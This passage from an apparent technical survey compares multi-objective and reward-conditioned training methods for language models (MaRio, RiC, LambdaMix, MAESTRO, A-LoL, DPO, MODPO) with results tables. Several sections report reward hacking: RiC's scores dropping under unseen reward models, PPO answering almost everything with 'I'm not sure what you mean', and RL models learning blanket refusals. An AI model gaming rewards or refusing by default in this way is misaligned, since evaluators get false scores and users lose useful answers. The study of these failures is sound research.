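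The correlations differ between question sets. On QuaRel, the consistency run raised plausibility from 0.71 to 0.73, but on QASC it lowered plausibility from 0.44 to 0.41. Training on correctness or diversity also lowered plausibility on QASC, and all three runs had a worse average than SFT on that set. Only the plausibility run beat SFT's QASC average, by 0.06 points.

The best single property to train on was plausibility on three sets and consistency on two, and a developer would have to train several models to find out which to use. MaRio did well on all five sets without that choice, which is a better argument for it than the claim that only MaRio can improve everything. It still required several runs, though, to choose between Classic and Additive and between token orders.

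The average also hides tradeoffs, as in the plausibility run on QuaRel. Its lead of 0.31 points over Classic MaRio is made up as follows:

- plausibility, 0.81 against 0.77: +1.00
- diversity, 0.93 against 0.97: −1.00
- accuracy, 80.62% against 79.89%: +0.18
- consistency, 0.20 against 0.19: +0.13

Compared with MaRio, the single-property model gains exactly as much in plausibility as it loses in diversity, so the ranking depends on a difference of four correct answers and 0.01 points of consistency. MaRio would rank higher if diversity counted twice as much as plausibility, and the single-property model would rank higher if those weights were reversed.

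Averaging each property separately also doesn't show how often the same text does well on all of them, whatever the weights. If 60% of a model's answers are correct and 60% of its rationales are plausible, the share with both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Hallinan and colleagues avoid this problem in STEER by multiplying the scores for each text before averaging, so a text gets a low score unless it does well on every property. A product may therefore be more useful for evaluating a model than for labelling its training data.

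### Later work

Ramnath and colleagues presented MaRio at ICLR 2024. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison on the five question sets or run MaRio on a newer language model. *Scaling Multimodal Search and Recommendation with Small Language Models* (2025), which uses a related technique called upside-down RL to control what a small model generates, notes that few others have applied that technique to language-model training.

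The closest test of the same idea comes from image generation. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge et al., 2025) trained a model with 0.36 billion parameters on 16 million captioned images. Seven reward models scored each image for properties such as beauty, agreement with the caption and scientific accuracy. As in MaRio, each reward had its own equal-sized bins and input token, and users asked for the top bin on all seven. Unlike MaRio, MIRO had no loop, so the model learned only from existing images.

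The researchers also trained models on single rewards and with one reward left out at a time, which Ramnath and colleagues don't report doing. In the table, GenEval is a separate test of whether an image matches the objects, numbers of objects, colours and positions in the prompt. ImageReward is a model that predicts which images people will prefer for a prompt.

| Rewards used as labels | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
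|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 5.18 | 0.52 |
| Aesthetic only | 33 | 6.65 | 0.00 |
| ImageReward only | 57 | 5.31 | 1.04 |
| All seven | 57 | 6.28 | 1.06 |
| All but aesthetic | 63 | 5.05 | 1.03 |
| All but ImageReward | 51 | 6.23 | 0.92 |

Training on the aesthetic reward alone produced attractive images that often didn't match the prompt. The model trained on all seven rewards kept most of the aesthetic gain and scored slightly higher on ImageReward than the model trained on ImageReward alone. This supports training on several rewards more clearly than MaRio's results on QuaRel and OpenBookQA do, because the aesthetic reward conflicts strongly with the others.

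The same table shows that adding a reward can lower scores. Removing the aesthetic reward raised the GenEval score from 57 to 63, while removing ImageReward lowered it to 51, about the level of the model with no rewards. Most single-reward models also matched the full model on GenEval, and the one trained for scientific accuracy scored 58.

MIRO's results don't come from conditioning alone. At each step in generating an image, the program makes one prediction with all the top tokens and another with all the bottom tokens, and combines them as

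(1 + ω) · (top prediction) − ω · (bottom prediction).

The weight ω sets how strongly this step pushes the image away from low-scoring images. MaRio has no such step, so it depends entirely on how much the tokens change the model's output.

Dufour and colleagues also tested two choices that MaRio either inherited from Quark or made without comparing alternatives. Replacing bins that hold equal numbers of examples with bins that cover equal ranges of scores left GenEval at 57 and changed the other measures only slightly. Adding the reward tokens only for the last tenth of training gave a GenEval score of 56 and an aesthetic score of 6.22, nearly the same as using them throughout. This last result is encouraging for methods like MaRio, which add tokens to a model after its general training.

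Using a separate token for each property preserves which one earned a high score, but each token still labels the whole text. In online RL, *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives each reward more influence over the words that determined it. For example, when a task requires a fixed format, the format reward depends only on a few tags. The method computes the same separate reward signals as GDPO, an online method that rescales each reward before adding them, and differs only in how it distributes them over the words. It had the best average results on all three tasks and all six models in the study, and it helped most on instructions with five to thirteen constraints.

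## Letting the user set the trade-off when the model is used

MaRio's users ask for the top bin on every property, so everyone gets the same balance. But people want different balances. An advice service for teenagers may prefer a chatbot that refuses risky questions, while a crime novelist may prefer one that answers them. Training one model that takes the balance as an input takes less compute than training a separate model for each balance.

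### Rewards-in-Context

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built such a model by extending reward-conditioned training in *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC). RiC labels outputs with their own scores, as MaRio does, but writes the scores in the prompt as ordinary numbers instead of sorting them into bins. Training then goes as follows:

1. Reward models score every answer in an existing dataset. RiC rescales each reward to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounds the scores to one decimal place and adds them to the prompt, each after a marker for its reward.
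2. The model trains by SFT to write each answer, given its prompt and scores.
3. The model answers 20,000 prompts from the training set again. This time RiC requests the maximum score on every reward except one, and a random score on that one.
4. The reward models score the new answers. RiC discards any answer that is at or below a threshold on every reward, labels the rest with the scores they actually got, and trains the model on them together with some of the original answers.

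Steps 3 and 4 make up one online round. They are useful because most answers in the original dataset have middling scores, and few lie near the Pareto front.

The threshold for each reward is the 70th percentile of its scores. RiC keeps any answer that passes at least one threshold, so it keeps a perfectly harmless refusal even if it is useless. If two scores are unrelated, this rule keeps 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of answers. A filter that required high scores on both rewards would keep only 9%, and would remove the answers that score high on just one reward, which users with strong preferences want.

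RiC has no KL penalty. Yang and colleagues mixed original answers into the training data to stop the model from drifting, but leaving them out made little difference. Most of the gain from the online rounds came from the new answers, and discarding low-scoring ones helped only slightly.

### From weights to requested scores

Users can set preference weights, such as 0.7 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness, more easily than they can name the scores an answer should get. RiC therefore needs a rule that turns these weights into requested scores.

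Let zᵢ be the requested score for reward i as a fraction of its range, so that 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest, and let wᵢ be the user's weight. The best requests maximise the weighted sum Σ wᵢzᵢ. Without a limit, every request would be 1. But high scores on one reward usually cost something on another, so Yang and colleagues assume that the achievable combinations satisfy

(Σ zᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1.

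The number p sets the shape of the assumed front. With two rewards, p = 2 gives a quarter circle, and larger values move the curve towards the corner where both scores are at their maximum.

At the best point on the curve, a small change in any request must bring the same gain per unit of the limit it uses up. Setting the derivative of Σ wᵢzᵢ − u(Σ zᵢᵖ − 1) to zero, where u is the price of relaxing the limit, gives wᵢ = u · p · zᵢᵖ⁻¹. Each request is therefore proportional to wᵢ^(1/(p−1)). Rescaling the requests so that they lie exactly on the curve gives

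zᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(p−1)) / (Σⱼ wⱼ^(p/(p−1)))^(1/p).

For p = 2, each request is its weight divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the divisor is √(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.76, and the requests are 0.92 and 0.39.

As p goes to infinity, the only constraint is that no request may exceed 1. The best request is then 1 for every reward, whatever the weights, which would leave the user no control. Yang and colleagues instead use a practical rule. With N rewards, any reward whose weight is at least 1/N gets a request of 1, and any other gets N · wᵢ. Here harmlessness has a weight of 0.7, which is above 1/2, so it gets 1, and helpfulness gets 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

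The simplest alternative is a linear rule that uses the weights themselves as the requests. The table compares the three. In the experiments, the range extended about four standard deviations on either side of the average, so the last column gives each request in standard deviations.

| Rule | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.30 | +1.6 and −1.6 |
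| p = 2 | 0.92 | 0.39 | +3.4 and −0.8 |
| p = ∞ | 1.00 | 0.60 | +4.0 and +0.8 |

The linear rule sets lower requested scores than the other rules for both rewards, so using it lowers harmlessness without raising helpfulness. At equal weights, it sets both requested scores to 0.5, the average for each reward, and the model has learned to give an average answer when it receives those scores. In Yang and colleagues' tests, p = 2 and p = ∞ gave very similar results, and both beat the linear rule.

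All three rules turn a weight of 0 into a request for the lowest possible score, even though it means only that the user doesn't care about the property. In one test conversation, a user wanted to get a job as a bank teller under a fake identity. With no weight on harmlessness, RiC's model listed the forged documents to get. With equal weights it gave ordinary advice on applying for a job, and with all the weight on harmlessness it replied that it didn't understand the question. A developer could raise the bottom of the range for harmlessness so that no user can request the worst answers.

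The p = ∞ rule is also better suited to two rewards than to three. With two, it always sets at least one request to the maximum, as the online rounds do. With three rewards weighted 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it sets the requests to 1, 0.6 and 0.6. The online rounds lower only one request at a time, so they never train the model on this combination.

### Results and cost

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on two tasks. One was answering users' questions, with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The other was summarising Reddit posts, with two rewards for human preference and one for faithfulness to the post. They compared RiC with separate RL runs, each using PPO to optimise one weighted sum of the rewards, and with Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per reward and averages their parameters.

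On 2,000 test prompts, RiC's average scores formed a better front than either baseline's on both tasks. Training on the original dataset alone gave a good front, and the online rounds improved it. RiC also gave the most balanced results when all three assistant rewards had equal weights.

RiC's lead on summaries may have come partly from the model it started from. Llama-2 scored well on faithfulness before any fine-tuning, and SFT on preferred summaries lowered that score. Both baselines started from the SFT model, while RiC started from the original one. Yang and colleagues suggest that RiC did well because it kept the original model's faithfulness.

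RiC did poorly when two rewards were positively correlated. In one test, the rewards were a summary's length and reading difficulty, which had a correlation of 0.35. A user might want a short but difficult summary, but changing the weights produced no clear front. The researchers suspect that the model learned the correlation and responded mainly to one of the two requests.

RiC's main selling point was that it needed less compute, which Yang and colleagues put at around 10% of that used by separate RL runs. That figure depends on how many trade-offs the RL runs cover. A later comparison in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) used the same base model but a different dataset and newer hardware. The table gives the GPU hours for two rewards, with the number of RL runs in brackets.

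| Method | Yang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate RL runs | 1,477.1 (5) | 101.94 (11) |
| Rewarded Soups | 622.7 (2) | 18.53 (2) |
| RiC, original dataset only | 54.0 | – |
| RiC, one online round | 103.6 | – |
| RiC, two online rounds | 153.2 | – |
| RiC, as run by Lee and colleagues | – | 20.12 |

In the first comparison, one RL run took about 295 GPU hours, and RiC with two online rounds took about half that. This was about 10% of the GPU hours for five RL runs, one per trade-off, and would have been about 5% with eleven trade-offs. Rewarded Soups took about four times as many GPU hours as RiC. Its compute grows with the number of rewards, not the number of trade-offs.

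In the second comparison, one RL run took only about 9 GPU hours. RiC used more GPU hours than two such runs combined and slightly more than Rewarded Soups. Its compute advantage therefore depends heavily on how efficient the competing RL training is.

### Asking for a score and stating a weight

A requested score of 0.3 and a preference weight of 0.3 call for different answers. A model that follows the requested score writes an answer that scores 0.3 on that property. The weight describes how much the user cares about the property, so the model should still score as high on it as it can without lowering its other scores too much.

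Conditioning on scores and conditioning on weights also need different training data. RiC and MaRio can label any existing answer with its scores, but those scores don't determine a weight, because an answer that scores well on both helpfulness and harmlessness could be the best available one for many different weights. Methods that train on weights therefore usually pick some weights, generate an answer and reward it by the weighted sum of its scores.

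In 2023, Dong and colleagues introduced SteerLM, which conditions a language model on scores for properties such as helpfulness. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, an attribute prediction model scores existing answers, and a language model then trains by SFT to write each answer given its scores. *HelpSteer* used whole-number scores from 0 to 4 and Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. According to Abadal Lloret and colleagues, the original method is one large SFT run on existing datasets, optionally followed by a single round of new samples. In their own version of SteerLM, the model moved far from its SFT starting point and its text had very high perplexity.

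SteerLM has no rule for turning priorities into requests, so the user has to know which combinations of labels are realistic. Its training also doesn't check whether the answers match the requested labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024) adds this check in SteerLM 2.0. The SteerLM model generates several answers to each prompt, and a KL term then moves the new model towards the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the requested labels, which is also the distribution that ideal reward-conditioned training would learn. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses the label format as a baseline, fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations with a list of attributes and levels in each prompt.

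Scores are better when the user wants a particular level of a property, such as a reading difficulty suited to ten-year-olds, because a weight can only push difficulty up or down against the other properties. Weights are more convenient for properties that everyone wants more of, since the user doesn't need to know which scores are achievable.

Some methods combine the two ideas. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which writes the weights in the prompt and trains with PPO. Part of its objective is the usual weighted sum of rewards. The other part treats the weights as target scores, penalising the squared distance between them and the average rewards when that distance exceeds a set tolerance. When an average reward is above its weight, this penalty pushes it down, even though the user would be happy with a higher reward. MOC adjusts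 the balance between the two parts during training.

One experiment suggests why it is hard to infer weights from scores. In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to propose reward weights for each prompt while the language model learned to use them. They also tried replacing these with weights computed from the answers' own scores, making each reward's weight proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ controls how much the weights differ. This gave worse results than random weights, probably because the formula keeps only the differences between scores. An answer that scores 2 on both rewards gets the same weights, 0.5 and 0.5, as one that scores −2 on both.

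### Weights in the prompt or in the parameters

Preference weights can enter a model as text in the prompt or through changes to its parameters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and adapts these methods to let users set how much risk a model takes.

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) developed a method of the second kind in *Conditional Language Policy* (CLP). CLP keeps one copy of some of the model's parameters for each reward, and mixes them according to the weights:

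θ(w) = Σ wᵢ · θᵢ.

If a parameter is 2.0 in the harmlessness copy and 1.0 in the helpfulness copy, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.7. At each training step, the program picks random weights, mixes the copies, has the mixed model write an answer, and updates the copies with RL to raise the weighted reward minus a KL penalty. A user can also move the model back towards its original behaviour by mixing in some of the original parameters.

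Rewarded Soups uses the same kind of average but trains each copy separately, so it never trains the mixtures. Separate training gives it an advantage when all the weight is on one reward, because one of its copies was trained for exactly that. CLP did better when three rewards all had some weight. Copying only the attention layers, which relate words to each other, worked nearly as well as copying the whole model and needed about 20% of the extra memory. Copying only the last layer gave much less control.

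Models that received the weights in the prompt reached good combinations of scores on news summaries, but changing the weights had little effect. With 60 million parameters, all the weights led to nearly the same result, while with 770 million the results were much more spread out. Longer training also helped, but the prompt version took about 60,000 steps to respond clearly to the weights, while CLP took 10,000. When another language model judged the summaries for the property the user had emphasised, the attention version of CLP had a win rate 16.5 percentage points higher than the prompt version's.

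Model size and training length could therefore explain much of the gap, and the models in these tests were very small by current standards. Karouzos and Aletras (2026) tested newer models in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, freezes the original model and trains one adapter (a small set of extra parameters) for each reward. The user's weights set the mixture of adapters, and the same weights combine the rewards during training.

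The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on prompts where helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. Each number is the difference between the highest and lowest average score across eleven weight settings, so a larger number means the user has more control.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 0.300 | 0.379 |
| LambdaMix | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Varied adapter mixture, fixed reward weights | 0.116 | 0.108 |
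| Fixed adapter mixture, varied reward weights | 0.138 | 0.175 |

LambdaMix gave the user more than five times as much control as putting the weights in the prompt. The versions in the last two rows have the same adapters as LambdaMix, but they responded less to the weights than the prompt version did, so mixing parameters isn't enough on its own. The effect was large only when each mixture was trained on the matching balance of rewards.

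LambdaMix achieved its wider range without making the answers worse. At equal weights, it scored 5.586 on helpfulness, compared with 5.380 for the corresponding prompt version, and 8.487 on harmlessness, compared with 8.164. It also beat all ten models that the researchers had trained for a single fixed balance. LambdaMix and the prompt version each generated 32,000 answers in training, while five fixed-balance models needed 160,000 in total.

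The choice of weights mattered even more on mathematics problems with extra instructions about format, length or wording. Raising the weight on correctness from 0 to 1 increased the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6's accuracy from 47.0% to 95.3% but reduced the share of instructions it followed from 97.8% to 74.5%. Karouzos and Aletras tested only two rewards at a time, and on Olmo 3 7B a system that chooses among separately trained adapters offered a better set of trade-offs than this method.

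The user's weights control the average scores, but not necessarily the scores of a single answer. For a question about manipulative marketing, moving the weight from harmlessness to helpfulness in two steps raised the helpfulness score from 4.7 to 5.7 and then to 8.0. The harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8 even though its weight had dropped to zero.

Lee and colleagues provide the main evidence for prompts. Their method, MAESTRO, begins each prompt with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", adds a description of each property, and trains Llama-2 7B with PPO. It produced better trade-offs than RiC and than Panacea, a method that puts the weights into the model's adapters. It also used the fewest GPU hours of the methods they compared, at 8.95.

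Earlier prompt methods draw the weights to train on from a distribution that stays fixed throughout training. Lee and colleagues found that drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it made the model give nearly the same result whatever the weights. Drawing mostly extreme weights fixed this. MO-ODPO, a prompt method that Gupta and colleagues published in 2025, requires developers to tune the distribution for each task. MAESTRO differs mainly in that it shifts the distribution during training towards the weights for which the current model earns the lowest weighted reward.

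The model's ability to follow weights also carried over from the pair of properties it was trained on to a different pair, where its range was four to five times as wide as the untrained model's. The weak results for prompts in the other two papers may therefore come partly from the choice of training weights. No published study compares LambdaMix with MAESTRO, so it is unclear which would do better on the same model.

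### RiC as a baseline

Three of the 2026 papers also compared their own methods with RiC. He et al. used two pairs of rewards, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness, and the table gives averages over both pairs. Rank agreement measures whether raising a weight moves the balance of scores in the right direction, and 1 means it always does. Hypervolume is the area of score combinations that a method's results match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point.

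| Method | Models trained | Rank agreement | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiC | 1 | 0.85 | 7.974 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 0.98 | 7.502 |
| Separate RL runs | 5 | 1.00 | 7.908 |
| MOC | 1 | 1.00 | 12.198 |

RiC's hypervolume was slightly better than that of the two older RL methods, which agrees with its original results, but RiC followed the weights least reliably. Its rank agreement for humour and helpfulness was 0.78, so about one in nine pairs of settings came out in the wrong order. MOC's large lead in hypervolume came mostly from humour and helpfulness (14.176 against 6.692). The gap was much smaller for harmlessness and helpfulness (10.220 against 9.257).

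He and colleagues argue that RiC falls behind because it only imitates scored answers and has no step that directly raises the reward. Its online rounds partly make up for this by adding better answers to imitate.

Xu and colleagues found similar instability with Qwen3-4B. RiC sometimes got very high scores, but raising a property's weight could lower its score. For harmlessness and humour, the results were excellent at weights of 0.5 and 0.6 but got worse at higher weights. The p = ∞ rule may explain this. Once the weight on harmlessness reaches 0.5, RiC already requests the maximum harmlessness score, so a higher weight only lowers the humour score it requests. If the less humorous answers in the data aren't also more harmless, this makes the model's answers less humorous without making them more harmless.

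Lee and colleagues found a more serious weakness in RiC when they rescored each method's existing answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, using reward models that none of the methods had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's scores fell sharply. This suggests reward hacking, which RiC's original evaluation could not have detected because it used the same reward models for the labels and the test scores.

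Comparisons like these tend to favour the new method, because researchers usually tune their own system more carefully than its rivals. For example, MOC beat every baseline in its own paper, but when Karouzos and Aletras built their own version and trained it with a different RL algorithm on Qwen3.5-9B, it had a lower hypervolume than simply putting the weights in the prompt, and changing the weights had less effect.

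## Other ways to learn from a fixed set of scored outputs

Quark, MaRio and RiC all put an output's scores into the model's input. A developer with the same scored outputs could instead use the scores to choose which outputs the model imitates, or how strongly it imitates each one.

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) compared these options in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT. A reward model scored about 100,000 answers for helpfulness, and the researchers rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the table, R is the rescaled score.

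| Method | What training maximises for each answer y |
|---|---|
| Filtering | log π(y given x) if R is above 0, otherwise nothing |
| Reward weighting | exp(R/β) · log π(y given x) |
| Conditioning | log π(y given x and R) |

For conditioning, Hu and colleagues wrote the score in the prompt as a number, as in the later method RiC. They also trained a model with PPO on the same prompts. GPT-4 then rated every model's answers to 160 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

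| Method | Average rating | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward weighting | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditioning | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Human reviewers also rated conditioning the same as PPO and ranked reward weighting last. But they ranked filtering above SFT, so the order of those two is unclear.

Weighting probably did poorly because β was set to 5. Most scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, and at β = 5 an answer at the top of that range gets only 2.7 times the weight of one at the bottom. Some of the data came from pairs of good and bad answers, so the weighted model imitated many bad answers almost as strongly as good ones.

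Longer answers may also have helped the conditioned model's ratings. Asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, the weighted model replied only "Technological progress", while the conditioned model wrote a full paragraph. The human reviewers judged richness, clarity and friendliness, but not truth. Asked how many text messages people send each minute, the conditioned model said 200 million and the PPO model gave a daily figure equal to about 49 million a minute. At least one of these answers is badly wrong, but GPT-4 scored them 9 and 7.

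### What each method learns from bad outputs

Adding a fourth explanation to the museum example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose the dataset contains each text once: A (plausible but repetitive), B (middling in both plausibility and variety), C (varied, but falsely claims that the museum moved to Osaka) and the new one, D ("The museum is in New York, and taxis can't drive to New York"). The scores are again invented.

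Filtering and weighting need a single score for each text, so the example adds the two scores and rescales the sum as Hu and colleagues did. Each percentage is the chance that an ideally trained model writes that text.

| Text | Plausible | Free of repetition | Rescaled sum | Filtering | Weighting, β = 5 | Weighting, β = 0.5 | Reward tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.33 | 0% | 23% | 2% | high, low |
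| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.00 | 0% | 20% | under 1% | low, low |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.33 | 0% | 23% | 2% | low, high |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.67 | 100% | 34% | 96% | high, high |

The filtered model learns nothing from A, B and C. It has only one example left to train on, so it is more likely to overfit, as the model in Quark's best-bin run did.

The weighted model imitates all four texts. Even C, which makes a false claim about Osaka, has a positive weight, so each training step on C makes that claim more likely. Only D's larger weight counteracts this, and at β = 5 its effect is weak.

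The conditioned model also imitates C, but under the labels "low plausibility" and "no repetition". It therefore learns to write varied prose from C and D, and plausible explanations from A and D. When a user asks for two high scores, an ideal model writes D every time. As with Quark, the drawback is that it can still write C on request. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, when a user asked for time-management advice with a score of −5, the model replied with a request to write Python code.

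Filtering works better when the model keeps generating new candidates. STaR (2022) samples rationales, fine-tunes on those that lead to a correct answer, and repeats. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the correct answer and prompts it for a rationale that leads to that answer. RAFT (2023) samples several outputs per prompt and trains on the one with the highest reward. ReST (2023) samples a large batch and trains on it several times, raising the score threshold each time.

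RAFT keeps the best output for every prompt, even if it is poor, while a single score threshold can remove all the outputs for a hard prompt. With several properties, the developer must either merge the scores or set a threshold for each property. MaRio used a separate threshold for each of its four properties, which probably discarded too much data.

### Weighting by advantage

An output's *advantage* is its score minus the score that the model normally gets on the same prompt. In the earlier toxicity example, the best argument and the worst recipe have almost equal raw scores, but their advantages are 0.37 and −0.04.

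Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, built an offline method on this idea, called A-LoL. It starts from an SFT model π₀ and trains a small network to predict V(x), the reward that model can expect on prompt x. For each output in the dataset, A-LoL then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(R − V(x)) · [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] · ∇ log π(y | x).

The last factor is the direction that makes the output more likely, which SFT also follows. The middle factor is the ratio of the output's current probability to its original one, and A-LoL keeps it between 0.1 and 1.9. A-LoL discards every output with a negative advantage and samples the rest more often the larger their advantage. Setting the first two factors to 1 gives SFT, and other choices for them give filtering or reward weighting.

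The middle factor works less well for long texts because it is a product over all the tokens. If each token in a 40-token answer becomes 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes 2.2 times as likely, which exceeds the upper limit. In one experiment, 89% of answers fell outside the limits. A variant that computes the factor separately for each token had only 24% of tokens outside them and produced more varied text.

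A-LoL handles several properties by adding their scores. Baheti and colleagues tested this by training a 355-million-parameter chatbot to reply to Reddit comments. Five programs scored each reply from 0 to 1 for fluency, safety, engagement, likely upvotes and variety of wording. One training set held 88,000 popular replies, and another held 87,000 that Reddit users had voted down. The table gives the sum of the five scores on test comments.

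| Training method | Trained on popular replies | Trained on unpopular replies |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.93 | 2.87 |
| Reward weighting | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| A-LoL | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| A-LoL, per token | 3.28 | 3.18 |

Reward weighting barely helped, perhaps because the weights differed too little between better and worse replies. The experiment used the reward itself as the weight, so a reply scoring 3.3 would count only 1.3 times as much as one scoring 2.5. Subtracting an expected score of 2.9 would give the better reply a weight of 0.4 and remove the other, which falls below it.

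A-LoL discarded 48% of the unpopular replies and 36% of the popular ones. On popular replies, the per-token version raised the summed score by 0.35, but 0.29 of that came from engagement and likely upvotes. Safety rose by 0.04, and fluency and variety by 0.01 each. The same programs supplied the training rewards and the test scores, with no human check.

PPO exploited the summed reward more severely. It raised fluency and safety to about 0.97 by answering almost everything with replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean", while engagement fell from 0.47 to 0.34. A-LoL learns only from replies that people wrote, which makes this shortcut harder to find.

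The second multi-reward experiment used a dataset of conversations in which one speaker is supposed to rely on a given piece of text. Earlier researchers had found that only 24% of the replies were faithful to the text, and had written a smaller, corrected dataset. The reward was the sum of scores for faithfulness, fluency, engagement and variety.

| Model | Sum of four scores | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
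| SFT on flawed data | 2.52 | 0.64 |
| A-LoL per token on flawed data | 2.88 | 0.91 |
| SFT on corrected data | 2.89 | 0.99 |

A-LoL nearly matched the corrected data on total score, but not on faithfulness, the property the correction was meant to fix. Small gains in the other three scores compensated for its lower faithfulness.

Baheti and colleagues acknowledge that A-LoL helps little when all the data is bad, because it would discard almost everything. The reward also has to match the final measure. In a preliminary test on translation, rewarding similarity of meaning did not improve scores that count matching words.

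### Values for single tokens

A-LoL gives a whole text one advantage, so a good opening gets no credit if the ending spoils it. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) introduced ILQL, which estimates values token by token. It learns Q(h, v), the reward to expect after writing token v when the text so far is h, and V(h), the reward to expect from h before choosing a token. When the model writes, ILQL changes its original probabilities to

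π(v | h) ∝ π₀(v | h) · exp(β · [Q(h, v) − V(h)]).

Here a larger β means a stronger shift. Suppose the model is about to name the museum's location and gives "Tokyo" a probability of 60% and "New" 40%. If their advantages are −0.5 and 0.4 and β is 2, the new probabilities are 20% and 80%.

According to its paper, ILQL owes much of its stability to not training a separate policy. The dataset covers few of the possible tokens, so ILQL also adds a training term that keeps the value estimates conservative. Without this term, a token that rarely occurs in the data could get an unrealistically high value.

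Learning values can let a model combine good parts of different outputs, which imitation does not do reliably. But it requires extra networks, which must also run when the model generates text. ILQL works with a single reward, so the developer must merge the scores for several properties into one before training. Baheti and colleagues left ILQL out of their comparison because it changes the model's architecture.

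### Preference pairs

Many datasets record which of two answers an annotator preferred, rather than a score for each answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on these preferences without a separate reward model.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set out the derivation and extend it to several properties. Solving the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) rescaled, for the reward gives

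r(y) = β · h(y) + constant, where h(y) = log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO assumes that an annotator prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It then minimises

−log σ(β · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]).

Unlike filtering, DPO learns directly from the bad answer in each pair, whose probability it pushes down relative to the good one.

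Baheti and colleagues compared DPO with the methods above on a single reward for helpful and harmless conversation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with each method. The dataset's preferred answers averaged 46.7 in length.

| Method | Average reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Reward weighting | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| A-LoL, per token | 57.6 | 40.1 |
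| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 |

The model trained with DPO had the highest reward but wrote long, repetitive answers. When a user asked how to take revenge on a former girlfriend, it repeated that it was not a person but a system until it reached the length limit. Human judges found answers from the per-token version of A-LoL safer than the dataset's preferred answers in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for DPO. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 conversations, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

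The pairs also included bad answers marked as "preferred", since the label only means better than the alternative. A-LoL discarded about a third of the preferred answers. The researchers read the 50 with the lowest advantage and found 26 of them offensive or malicious.

### Adding a second property to the pairs

Zhou and colleagues call their extension MODPO. It needs pairs for one property and a reward model for each of the others. With weights w₁ for the property that the pairs rank and w₂ for the second, it minimises

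−log σ((1/w₁) · [β · (h(preferred) − h(rejected)) − w₂ · (r₂(preferred) − r₂(rejected))]).

The last term is a margin, set by how much better one answer is than the other on the second property. Suppose the pairs rank plausibility, and take texts A and D from the table. A has the higher plausibility score, 0.9 against 0.8, but is 0.7 worse on repetition. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when h(A) − h(D) = −3. The ratio of D's probability to A's is then about 20 times what it was before training, even though A is labelled as the better text. RL would give the same result with the weighted sum as its reward, which is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for D.

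In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on answering questions from a given text, MODPO matched or beat RL on the weighted sum. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours instead of 13.8 on the first task and 9.4 instead of 34.0 on the second. RL was slightly better on harmlessness, possibly because models trained with it quickly learn to refuse to answer, which is harmless. Each MODPO model has one fixed balance, so offering six balances takes six training runs. The tests used automatic judges throughout.

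Two simpler extensions of DPO did worse. One trained a separate model for each property and averaged the models' parameters, and the other trained on both sets of pairs with a weighted loss. *MidPO* (2025) describes a common shortcut for safety training, where developers add a margin only for safety because ordinary preference data already reflects helpfulness.

### When the labels disagree

MODPO still needs reward models. Methods that use only pairs avoid them, but lose information about how large each difference is. With one label per property, A is labeled better than D on plausibility, and D better than A on repetition. At equal weights, the gradients of the two losses initially cancel, so the model learns nothing from this pair, although D is far better on one property and barely worse on the other. Several annotators per pair would recover some of this information, because they would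 disagree more often about the close comparison.

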